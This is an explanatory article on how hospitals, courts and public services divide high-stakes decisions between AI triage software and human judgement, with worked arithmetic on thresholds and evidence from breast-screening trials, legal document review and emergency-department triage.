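# Machine triage and human judgement: how to divide high-stakes work between AI and people

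## What are triage, drafting and judgement, and why divide them?

Hospitals, courts and welfare offices face more decisions than their experts have time to make carefully, and many of them now use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the work. Often, software sorts the incoming cases or writes the first draft of a document, and a person makes the final decision. Whether this is the right way to divide the work is partly a factual question (who makes fewer mistakes, and on which cases) and partly an ethical one.

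A hospital group might have 10,000 chest scans waiting and ten specialists to read them. If one scan takes six minutes, a specialist can read 80 in an eight-hour day and all ten can read 800, so the last scan waits twelve and a half working days. Some patients cannot wait that long, so a person or a piece of software has to choose which scans the specialists read first. This is triage, which means sorting cases by urgency or risk so that limited attention goes to some before, or instead of, others. The definition includes "instead of" because an overloaded department may never get to the lowest-priority cases.

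Drafting means writing the first version of the document that will record the decision. Here that is the radiology report; in a benefits office it might be the letter refusing a claim. Judgement means forming a view of what a case is and what should happen to it. The final decision settles what happens to a case unless someone later reopens it. When a specialist signs a report with no abnormal findings and the patient goes home, the signature is the final decision, whether a person or a machine wrote the report.

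### How to measure a sorting machine

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 scans show the disease. The prevalence, the share of all cases that have the condition, is then 1%. The software gives every scan a score, and the hospital picks a threshold. Scans that score above the threshold get a flag and go to the front of the queue. Sensitivity is the share of scans with the disease that get a flag. Specificity is the share of scans without the disease that don't get one.

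If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the software flags 90 of the 100 diseased scans and 990 of the 9,900 healthy ones. The specialists open 1,080 flagged scans and find disease in about one in twelve. That proportion is low for a tool that is "90% accurate" because only 1% of the scans show disease. Suppose the hospital then raises the threshold, so that sensitivity drops to 70% and specificity rises to 98%. The software now flags only 268 scans, and about one in four is a true case, but it misses 30 patients instead of ten. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better model.

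At the lower threshold, the specialists finish the flagged scans, including those of 90 sick patients, in under a day and a half. The ten sick patients the software missed wait with the unflagged scans for about seven days on average, slightly longer than the six and a quarter days they would have waited in an unsorted queue.

Calibration also matters, and is easy to confuse with accuracy. It is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the software is well calibrated, about one in five of the scans it gives a 20% chance of disease will turn out to show disease. A model can rank cases very well and still be poorly calibrated. If every score from a calibrated model were halved, the order of the queue would stay the same, but a scan marked 10% would carry a 20% risk. That is acceptable if a hospital only wants to know which scan to open next, but not if it wants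 to send home everyone whose risk is under 2%.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, and economists have used "judgement" in a narrower sense for assessing this. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, treat AI as an improvement in prediction and reserve "judgement" for determining payoffs, or how good or bad each possible outcome would be. In their model, the decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which has the same payoff whatever the facts are, and a risky action, whose payoff depends on them.

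A benefits office fits the model well. It can pay a claim at once, which is risky, or hold it for investigation, which is safe. Set the payoff of investigating at zero, let G be the gain from promptly paying an honest claimant, L the loss from paying a false claim, and q the probability that the claim is false. Paying at once is the better choice when (1 − q) × G is greater than q × L, or in other words when q is below G / (G + L). With G at 10 and L at 90, the office should investigate every claim with more than a 10% chance of being false. If the office decides that delay hurts honest claimants three times as much as it had assumed, G becomes 30 and the threshold moves to 25%. The software's scores have not changed at all between the two policies. (The formula also shows why calibration matters, since q has to be a real probability for the comparison to mean anything.)

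A second paper, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), assigns judgement to cases where nobody can write the objective as code. It also finds that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

### Three ways to divide the work

In a division by stage, the software does one step of every case and a person does the next. For example, the software ranks all 10,000 scans and the specialists read them in that order, or the software drafts all 10,000 reports and the specialists correct and sign them. A person can also go first, as when doctors choose which patients to scan and the software then ranks the scans.

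In a division by case, the machine settles some cases alone and a person settles the others. The hospital might let the software close the 6,000 scans with the lowest scores and keep 4,000 for its specialists. This needs a deferral rule, which determines when the machine passes a case to a person. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) describes one for medical appointments. An algorithm uses a classifier's confidence scores to assign n − b of n patients to time slots, and leaves the remaining b to a human decision-maker who has more accurate information about how likely each patient is to turn up. A second algorithm calculates the best value for b.

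Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol made a similar proposal for radiology in 2025. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes their "case allocation" model, in which AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and the two handle the rest together, depending on each scan's complexity and clarity. They proposed separating the roles because merging them can lead doctors to ignore the software or rely on it too much. Rajpurkar did not think the software was ready. In a press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, he said the turning point would come when a system could competently handle the range of tasks that a senior medical resident does.

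In the remaining arrangement, joint judgement, a person and a machine both judge the same case and someone combines their answers. This can improve accuracy because their errors may cancel. If a specialist and a machine each miss 10% of diseased scans, and their misses are independent, they will both miss the same scan only 1% of the time. But acting whenever either one flags a scan also produces more false alarms. If each has a specificity of 90%, the combined specificity falls to 81%. Most of the gain disappears if the specialist and the machine miss the same difficult scans. Researchers call it synergy when the pair does better than both the person alone and the machine alone, and whether this happens in practice has to be measured.

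A real queue of this kind is much larger than the invented one. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed over 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it predicted none. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled over the rollout, and patient mortality did not change. These rates measure agreement rather than accuracy, so the fall from 30% to 12% is consistent with the radiologists learning how good the software was, but also with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

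Management researchers sort the options in much the same way. Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019), in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, compare human and AI decisions on five factors: how specific the problem is, how far people can interpret the decision, how many alternatives there are, how fast the answer must come, and whether repeating the process gives the same result. From this they derive three structures: full delegation to AI; sequential decisions, with either AI or people going first; and aggregated decisions. Sequential decisions are division by stage, aggregated decisions are joint judgement, and full delegation is division by case with no cases left to people.

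### Where the idea came from

Comparing people with machines task by task goes back to air traffic control. In 1950 a working group of ten psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, began planning research for the US Air Navigation Development Board. Part of their job was to say what people should do in a future control system. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) listed six abilities at which people seemed better than the machines of the day: detecting very faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from many observations to a general principle), and exercising judgement. Machines seemed better at five: responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding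 information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once.

Engineers came to read the list as a rule that each task should go to whichever side does it better. The psychologists had been more careful, warning that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. They were right to hedge, because perceiving patterns was in the human column in 1951 and is now the usual reason for bringing in a machine. They saw judgement as largely a matter of memory. An experienced controller who meets an emergency not quite like any earlier one draws on cases that resemble it. The economists meant something different by judgement, and the difference matters because a person might be good at recognising odd cases but have no special authority about payoffs, or the reverse.

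The same chapter contains a recommendation that people quote far less often. Fitts and colleagues thought that people were poor monitors. They grow bored and inattentive during long stretches with nothing to do, and someone who has not been following the traffic cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. The group therefore suggested reversing the usual arrangement and having machines monitor people, for instance by making it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They presented this as a hypothesis that still needed testing in various kinds of work.

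Half a century later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a single task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. In the hospital, the scanner gathers information, the scoring software analyses it, the specialist chooses a diagnosis, and a doctor or a booking system acts on it. It can be hard to tell which stages a tool covers. Software that only displays a risk score stays at the analysis stage, while software that reorders the worklist by itself also covers choice and action, at least in deciding who gets attention first. A draft report spans two stages because it sets out findings and proposes a conclusion.

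Parasuraman and colleagues also insisted that automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. They wanted designers to judge a system first by its effects on the operator (workload, awareness of the situation, complacency, loss of skill) and only then by criteria such as the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. The Fitts list leaves out these effects on the operator because it compares people and machines as if each worked alone.

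### The usual argument, premise by premise

*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column republished in The Straits Times, describes the hope behind the common arrangement, that machines add speed, accuracy and productivity while people add expertise, context, judgement and accountability. The column is sceptical of this hope. It reports the arrangement in settings as different as weapons under "human control" and software at Amazon, where senior engineers reportedly have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. The hope contains at least four claims.

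One reason to divide the work is that machines find patterns consistently and at volume. Software does not tire, so it treats the ten-thousandth scan the same way as the first. Researchers can test this by giving people and machines the same large set of cases with known answers, then counting errors and inconsistencies.

Another is that high-stakes decisions involve unfamiliar facts and contested values, and that people handle both better. These are two separate claims, and a high-stakes decision need not involve unfamiliar facts or contested values. MIT CISR, a research centre on information systems, rates business decisions on ambiguity and risk separately. It regards routine decisions, which are low on both, as suitable for automation, but puts well-defined, high-risk decisions in another category, "consequential". So it makes sense to ask how often high-stakes cases are unfamiliar, and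 how well people and machines each handle the ones that are. Claims about contested values are harder to test. A survey can show that people disagree about G and L in the benefits office, but it can't determine whose numbers should count.

Researchers can test the claim that a person with the last word catches errors by planting known mistakes in a machine's output and counting how many the reviewers correct. They also need to count the overrides (decisions against the machine's recommendation) that replace a right answer with a wrong one, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

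The remaining claim, that someone must answer for the outcome, does not depend on who is more accurate. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), a study of British civil service work, used a language model to identify tasks that a team could automate. The model's instructions excluded any task that requires a specific person's accountability or legal authority, however well software might perform it. Researchers can test whether the named person has the time, information and power to change the result, but the rest of the claim is a moral and legal question.

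Any one of the four claims can fail while the others hold, and the remedy depends on which one fails. If reviewers catch few errors but someone still has to answer for the outcome, an institution might keep the human signature and find another way to check for errors. If machines do well on familiar cases and badly on strange ones, dividing the work by case looks more attractive than having a person sign everything. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test such claims separately. It reports an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

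## Why does sorting large numbers of cases suit machines?

Researchers have tested machine sorting most thoroughly in breast screening, where trials now cover well over 100,000 women. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists separately read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). If they disagree, colleagues discuss the scan and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, a step called arbitration or consensus. Most readings find nothing that needs follow-up. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) report in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* that Norway's programme recalled 3.2% of the women it screened in 2024 and found cancer in 0.63%.

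### What makes the task favourable

The cases are alike and numerous. A screening examination normally consists of the same four pictures, two of each breast, and the radiologist answers the same question about every woman. Norway's programme handled 247,122 examinations in 2024.

Software can learn from these cases because the right answer usually becomes known later. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious patch was cancer, and a cancer registry shows which of the women sent home went on to develop the disease. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* attributes the progress of these systems mainly to screening programmes' huge collections of mammograms with radiologists' assessments. Software trained on assessments alone would only learn to copy radiologists, including their mistakes. But Transpara 1.7, a commercial program used in two of the trials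 below, also learned from confirmed outcomes. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, it was trained on more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 cancers confirmed by biopsy and some that radiologists had previously missed. In Norway, 95 radiologists share about 494,000 readings a year and each sees about 33 screen-detected cancers, so one radiologist would need about 300 years to see 10,000.

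A machine can be useful for sorting scans without being better than a radiologist overall, because it only has to be reliable on the scans it scores as clearly normal, which are most of them. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a retrospective German study in which the software alone found 84.6% of the cancers and the average radiologist found 87.2%. When the software cleared the scans it scored as clearly normal and a radiologist read the rest with its help, they found 89.8%. Specificity also rose, from the radiologist's 93.4% to 94.4%.

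People often add that human readers get tired. This is plausible, since the median reading in Norway takes 25 seconds and readings there nearly always find nothing. Fitts's group had the same worry about air traffic controllers in 1951. How much fatigue matters in screening is less clear. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, give reasons why radiologists might do better on a shorter worklist with a higher share of cancers. They had no measurement of the gain, so they tested several assumptions, in which radiologists caught from 10% to 70% of the cancers they now miss.

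### What happens when the threshold moves

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 600 have cancer and 99,400 do not. If two radiologists read each woman's scan, that takes 200,000 readings. Software could instead clear every scan that scores below some threshold, without anyone reading it, and two radiologists would still read each of the others.

Bernstein and colleagues provide realistic error rates for this. They ran Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer within a year, on 114,229 old mammograms from one institution in California. Doctors had diagnosed cancer within 12 months of 864 of these mammograms. The table shows the results of applying the model's error rates at four thresholds to the 100,000 women. The last column counts only the cancers that radiologists had caught, since they would have missed some of the others anyway.

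| Threshold | Scans cleared | Human readings left | Cancers among cleared scans | Of these, caught by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clearing | 0 | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 9,900 | 180,200 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 36,100 | 127,800 | 34 | 21 |
| 0.10 | 56,000 | 88,000 | 85 | 52 |
| 0.20 | 74,700 | 50,600 | 155 | 98 |

At a threshold of 0.05, only about one cleared scan in 1,060 shows a cancer, mostly because cancer is rare. If the same model sorted 100,000 patients of whom 20% had cancer, the same threshold would clear about 30,000 of them, and one in 27 of those cleared would have the disease, which is too many to accept. Clearing cases therefore suits screening much better than it suits, say, a clinic for women who have already found a lump.

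Each increase in the table's threshold saves fewer readings per missed cancer. Going from no clearing to 0.05 saves about 3,400 readings for each cancer that radiologists would have caught. Going from 0.05 to 0.10 saves about 1,300 per cancer, and going from 0.10 to 0.20 saves only about 800. At one minute per reading and the 1,260 working hours that Hovda and colleagues count in a Norwegian radiologist's year, the 0.05 threshold frees just under one radiologist for a year and misses 21 cancers that double reading might have found. (Two readers would probably have caught a few more than 21, because American programmes normally use one.) Clearing would also have spared some healthy women extra tests, since 27% of those whom radiologists recalled needlessly in the Californian data scored below 0.05. Whether clearing is worthwhile depends on how much weight each of these outcomes gets, so some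 deferral rules assign an explicit value to human time.

Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a service could clear 36% of its scans without missing any more cancers in total. The estimate assumes that radiologists would improve as hoped, finding 30% of the cancers they now overlook among the remaining scans. In the Californian data, that means about 39 extra cancers found against 30 lost. The researchers call the 30% purely illustrative, and if the true figure were below about 23%, the service would miss more cancers than before. At the 0.20 threshold, even flawless reading of the remaining scans would not make up for the cancers lost.

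Mirai also sorts scans less well than some commercial products. In a Danish simulation by Lauritzen and colleagues, one such product, Transpara, cleared about 63% of 114,421 scans and sent the highest-scoring ones straight to recall. This approach detected 779 cancers in total, compared with 791 under ordinary double reading.

### Five ways to use the software

Clearing scans is only one way to use the software. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies covering about a million screens and grouped the studies by the software's role. The groups cover five workflows, which differ mainly in how much the software decides without a person.

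In the most modest of them, the software only outlines suspicious areas on the image, and radiologists still read every scan and make all the decisions. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites an experiment in which such marks raised sensitivity from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%, with almost no change in reading time. The number of readings stays the same, though each may be quicker. In PRAIM, a nationwide German study, the median reading time fell from 67 to 39 seconds.

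Software can also replace one of the two readers. A radiologist and the software assess the scan separately, and if both find nothing abnormal, the woman gets a normal result. If they disagree, the scan goes to arbitration by another radiologist or a consensus meeting. This form of joint judgement halves the number of initial readings by radiologists, but the two may disagree very often. In an Australian simulation, the number of scans going to arbitration roughly quadrupled, though in ScreenTrustCAD, a prospective Swedish study, it fell by 21%. A service could instead skip arbitration and recall every woman whom either reader flags, but in a German simulation of that rule, the recall rate could have risen from 13% to as much as 25%.

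A third option is to let the software set the number of readers, as in the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). The software, Transpara, gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those that scored 10 went to two, so a human read every scan. The radiologists saw the software's marks only on scans that scored 8 or higher. If about a tenth of scans score 10, then 100 scans need about 110 readings instead of 200. That is 45% fewer, close to the 44% reduction that the trial reported.

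When the software clears low-risk scans, as in the workflow in the table above, it settles those cases by itself. This is division by case, and no later human step could catch a mistake about a woman in the cleared group. The software can also send high-risk scans straight to recall, which leaves people with only the middle of the range. In the Danish simulation, scans scoring under 5 were classed as normal, scans above 9.989 went straight to recall, and two radiologists read everything in between.

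Sossavi and colleagues pooled the last three workflows as "triage". In the table below, a ratio of 1 means no difference from reading without AI, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Workflow | Studies | Change in initial readings | Cancers detected (ratio) | Recalls (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only marks the image | 2 | None | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |
| AI replaces one reader | 6 | 23% to 50% fewer | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
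| Triage (AI sets the number of readers, clears, or clears and recalls) | 5 | 19% to 63% fewer | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |

Triage comes out best, with fewer readings, fewer recalls and about as many cancers detected, but this ranking should be treated with caution. The triage studies generally chose thresholds that would preserve the programme's existing sensitivity, so detection ratios close to 1 are to be expected. Nine of the 13 studies were also retrospective simulations, in which researchers ran software on old scans and worked out what would have happened. The radiologists had made their decisions years earlier, without knowing that software would sort the scans, and might have behaved differently if they had known. Six of the 13 studies counted only cancers that screening had detected, so if software flagged a tumour that both radiologists had overlooked, the flag would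 probably have been counted as a false alarm.

### Does sorting miss more cancers?

The best test is to screen two groups of women with different methods and count the interval cancers in each, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and either before the next screening or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports them for MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

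There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cancers) and 1.76 in the control group (93 cancers). The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning they would count the new method as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than a fifth. The upper end of the interval is 1.18, so MASAI met the margin, though not by much.

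It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The data are compatible with a fall of 35% and with a rise of 18%. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000, with an interval running from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Yet Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the announcement from the university that led the trial, has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its title and lists "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" among the findings. That is correct as a count of what happened to these women, but many readers will take it as an effect of the software. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction at these rates, a trial would need more than a million women. (The trade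 site AuntMinnie managed a stranger version in its headline *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Interval cancers are by definition the ones that screening didn't find.)

The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.031), while specificity was 98.5% in both. These percentages imply that screening detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, or 76 more, in groups of nearly equal size. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had 11 fewer, and the most favourable end of the confidence interval is 37 fewer. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have come to light later, perhaps at the next screening, or never. Finding a cancer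 early often helps, but these results do not show how many of the 76 women benefited.

The MASAI trial is the strongest evidence so far for machine sorting in medicine. It was randomised and followed women for two years, and the sorting cut the reading workload by 44% with no sign of harm. However, the trial did not test clearing scans without a human reader.

### What if nobody reads the low-risk scans?

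The Spanish AITIC trial, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba, went further. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports its results for 31,301 women. In the AI strategy, scans that the Transpara software classed as low-risk counted as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. The software cleared nearly two-thirds of the scans, and the radiologists' workload was 63.6% lower.

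Detection rose by 15.2%, from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by almost as much, 14.8%, and failed the trial's non-inferiority test. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5% but wrongly says they met the test.) Because both rates rose together, a recalled woman's chance of having cancer stayed at roughly 13%. Detection and recalls were both stable among women who had digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a layered picture of the breast, instead of an ordinary mammogram. The extra cancers and recalls therefore came from the ordinary mammograms.

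AITIC compared its two strategies on the same women. Alongside the AI strategy, two radiologists read every scan in the standard way, including those the software had cleared. This paired design is efficient because differences between two groups of women cannot affect the comparison. It is also safe because the radiologists could still recall a woman if the software cleared a scan with a visible cancer. The trial could then record that cancer as a miss for the AI strategy.

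Such a comparison misses some cancers. If the software cleared a scan and both radiologists also judged it normal, nobody recalled the woman, and a cancer in that scan would not count as detected by either strategy. The detection rates therefore show which strategy found more of the cancers that at least one of them found, but only follow-up for interval cancers can show how many both missed. The standard readings also mean that no woman in the trial depended on the software alone, as she would if a hospital adopted the AI strategy and assigned the radiologists to other work.

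### Adjusting the threshold in a working clinic

One attraction of software is that managers can adjust its threshold precisely, which they cannot do with a radiologist's level of suspicion. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used this flexibility in GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area of Scotland. They compared 17 workflows that combined different uses of one program, Mia, with four vendor-set thresholds.

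In the live part of the study, two radiologists read each scan as usual, and Mia then flagged 1,345 scans that they had decided not to recall. Reviewers looked at these again, mostly for less than 30 seconds each, and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Routine reading had found cancer in 106 women, so the extra review increased detection by 10.4%.

The labour savings, by contrast, came from a simulation in which Mia replaced the second reader whenever Mia and the first reader both classed a scan as normal. Combined with the live extra check, this would have cut human readings by 31%, with recalls almost unchanged. That figure assumes that one person does each extra review. With three people, as in some of the actual reviews, the saving drops to 19%. A workflow tuned for labour alone would have saved 44% but missed one cancer that routine reading found. The women's three-year follow-up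 is still to come. The study's author affiliations include Kheiron, which developed Mia, but the researchers kept the analysis in a workspace separate from the company.

GEMINI also shows how much upkeep a threshold needs. The chosen setting flagged 14.6% of scans, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site, perhaps because the mammography machines had received new software since. Kheiron had recommended recalibrating the program first, but there wasn't time. About a tenth of the examinations Mia received fell outside its intended use, so it couldn't read them, and a coding error kept the images of nearly 5,000 women from reaching it at all. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers who deployed a different system across 12 London screening sites had to adjust it after 3,678 cases, moving to a more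 specific threshold for the last four weeks.

The programs also change. MASAI and AITIC both used Transpara 1.7, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on 117,709 screens. It measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with cancer scores higher than one without. This rose from 0.949 to 0.976 for cancers detected at screening, and from 0.908 to 0.928 when the researchers included interval cancers, which are harder to detect. The published trials may therefore understate what current software can do, but a hospital that upgrades needs to check that its old threshold still makes sense.

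### How much time does it save?

Using software to sort scans saves less time than the headline figures suggest, at least for radiologists who also do other work. Hovda and colleagues calculated that all the screen reading in Norway takes 6.5 radiologist-years annually, or 9% of the total workload at the country's breast centres. If software replaced one of the two readers on every scan, it would save half of that, or 4.5% of the radiologists' time. Sorting scans does not reduce the rest of their work, which is mostly examining women in person.

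Machine triage can increase radiologists' work if it leads to more recalls. At an hour per recall, Norwegian radiologists already spend about as long on recalled women as on reading. Raising the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would take another 4.6 radiologist-years, more than the 3.3 saved on reading. AITIC's much smaller increase, applied to the Norwegian figures, would add roughly 0.9 radiologist-years of recall work, while clearing 63.6% of the readings would save about 4.1. AITIC's approach would therefore still save time overall, though part of the burden would fall on women who underwent unnecessary tests.

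Britain will soon get much better data from a trial called EDITH, which began recruiting in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, according to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* reports that it will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether most scans need only one specialist instead of two. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, describes a control group and two AI groups. In one AI group, the software looks for cancers after the specialist has read the scan, and in the other it sorts the scans beforehand. A specialist will see every scan in all three groups, so the trial won't settle whether software can safely clear scans alone.

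### Sorting documents for a lawsuit

Lawyers have a similar problem when a company has to hand over every document relevant to a lawsuit. The company may hold millions of emails, most of which have nothing to do with the dispute. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some of the documents for relevance, software learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and the lawyers read down from the top. They stop when relevant documents become rare enough. Nobody reads the remaining documents, so the workflow is the same as clearing low-risk scans.

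The lawyers can check the documents they have left unread by reading a random sample of them. Suppose 500,000 documents remain unread and a sample of 1,500 contains three relevant ones. The lawyers would then estimate that about 1,000 relevant documents remain, though with so few in the sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 200 to 2,900. Litigators call the share of relevant documents in the unread pile "elusion". Bernstein and colleagues measure the same thing for cancers and call it the "false omission rate".

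Document review suits machines less well in some ways. No test can confirm that a document is relevant in the way a biopsy can confirm cancer, so the software learns from lawyers' opinions, and lawyers often disagree. Each lawsuit also raises new questions, so much of the learning has to start again. And documents differ greatly in importance, so a search that finds 95% of the relevant emails may still miss the one that would have decided the case.

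But lawyers can check the unread pile whenever they like, while a screening service has to wait years for interval cancers to appear. It could ask radiologists to read a sample of the cleared scans, but at a rate of one in 1,060, a sample of 3,000 would contain only about three cancers, and the radiologists would probably overlook some of those. Low prevalence makes it safer to clear cases without reading them, but it also means that radiologists would have to read a very large number of cleared scans to find the mistakes.

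## When does a ranking amount to a final decision?

A ranking only sets the order of work if staff eventually get through the whole list, and it amounts to a final decision for any case they never reach. Suppose a city receives 1,000 requests for emergency housing each week and its staff can examine 100. Software scores every request for urgency, staff open the top 100, and the rest lapse on Friday. The other 900 households get no housing, though nobody at the city has read their requests or decided to refuse them.

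With capacity for 100 requests, the city would leave 900 unopened under any method, including a lottery or first come, first served. The ranking determines which 900, so the software should be compared with whatever order the city used before, and decent software will probably do better. But the city should still judge the software as a decision-maker, because that is its role for nine requests in ten. The cut-off is also set by position in the list, not by level of need, so the same household with the same score might have its request opened in a quiet week but not in a busy one.

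### Why the mistakes stay hidden

Say that 50 of the 1,000 households are in real danger and that the top 100 includes 35 of them. Staff find a household in danger in about one file out of three, compared with one in 20 if they picked files at random, so the software looks excellent. The other 15 households are among the 900 whose files staff didn't open. The city's records cover only the opened files, so they would look the same whether the unopened files included five households in danger or 100.

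Retraining the software on those records can make things worse. If it underrates people who write very short applications, staff will rarely open their applications, and the software will get almost no examples that could correct it.

The remedy is to open some low-ranked files at random, as lawyers do with their unread documents. The city could give 90 of its weekly places to the highest scores and draw the other ten from the remaining 910 requests. In about five weeks out of six, those ten files would contain no emergency, so one week's sample is too small to show how many emergencies the ranking misses. Over a year, the city would open 520 randomly chosen files and find about nine emergencies. It could then estimate that the ranking passes over roughly 820 households in danger each year, with a plausible range from 370 to 1,550.

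If one in ten of the high-scoring files displaced by the sample was a true emergency, the city gives up finding about 52 emergencies a year to find nine others. Managers may find that hard to defend to the households concerned, but without the sample they cannot know whether the ranking works.

### Delay in the emergency department

A ranking can affect people even when staff get to every case. A low rank means delay, which may not matter for a sore throat but can kill someone with a collapsed lung. A high rank can also do harm if it makes the reviewer suspicious before reading the file.

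Delay is easiest to study in emergency departments, where a nurse normally gives each arriving patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Taylor and colleagues studied software that recommends a level to the nurse, at three American departments in one health system. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software works and what happened over about 170,000 visits. The software uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and mode of arrival to estimate the chances of three outcomes: critical care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and admission. If the chance of either of the first two is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends 3, 4 or 5, depending on the chance of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation with a short explanation and can choose another level.

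After the software arrived, the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share at level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The number at levels 1 and 2 stayed at about 22,700. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the software.

Level 3 patients often wait longest, because the sickest go straight in and departments send the mildest cases to a fast track. A patient who moves from level 3 to level 4 may well see a doctor sooner. But a seriously ill patient could end up on the fast track, and shorter stays can't rule that out. The study also compared the periods before and after the software arrived, between 2021 and 2023, when much else was changing in hospitals. The affiliations in the economic analysis include two diagnostics companies, Danaher and Radiometer.

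This ranking doesn't directly exclude anyone, because a nurse meets every patient. But a long enough delay can still exclude people, and 3,925 patients (2.2%) left before staff had decided what to do with them.

More sensitive software also delays other patients. Yesil (2026), in *AI Triage Catches Deterioration But Triggers False Alarms*, summarises a review of 27 studies of digital triage. The review's modelling suggests that, per 10,000 emergency visits, AI could prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses while causing 45 to 120 extra false alarms. That is three or four false alarms for each patient caught, and each one takes a place near the front of the queue. These figures are projections, and the accuracy of the underlying models varied greatly between sites.

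If delay is the harm, it makes sense to train software to minimise it. Itai Gurvich and Jan Van Mieghem compared two algorithms for chest X-rays, one that makes a diagnosis and then assigns a priority, and one that assigns the priority directly. Kellogg Insight's *AI takes on triage* reports that the direct version gave a lower total cost of waiting on a set of existing X-rays. Confusing two equally urgent diseases counts as an error for a diagnostic model, although the mistake doesn't change the order of the queue.

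### When a chatbot says to stay at home

Chatbots that advise people how urgently to seek care also perform triage, but outside any institution. If a chatbot tells someone with a dangerous illness to rest at home, and the person does, no clinician hears about the case. A hospital can review a sample of its low-ranked patients, but no health service has a list of the people who stayed at home on a chatbot's advice.

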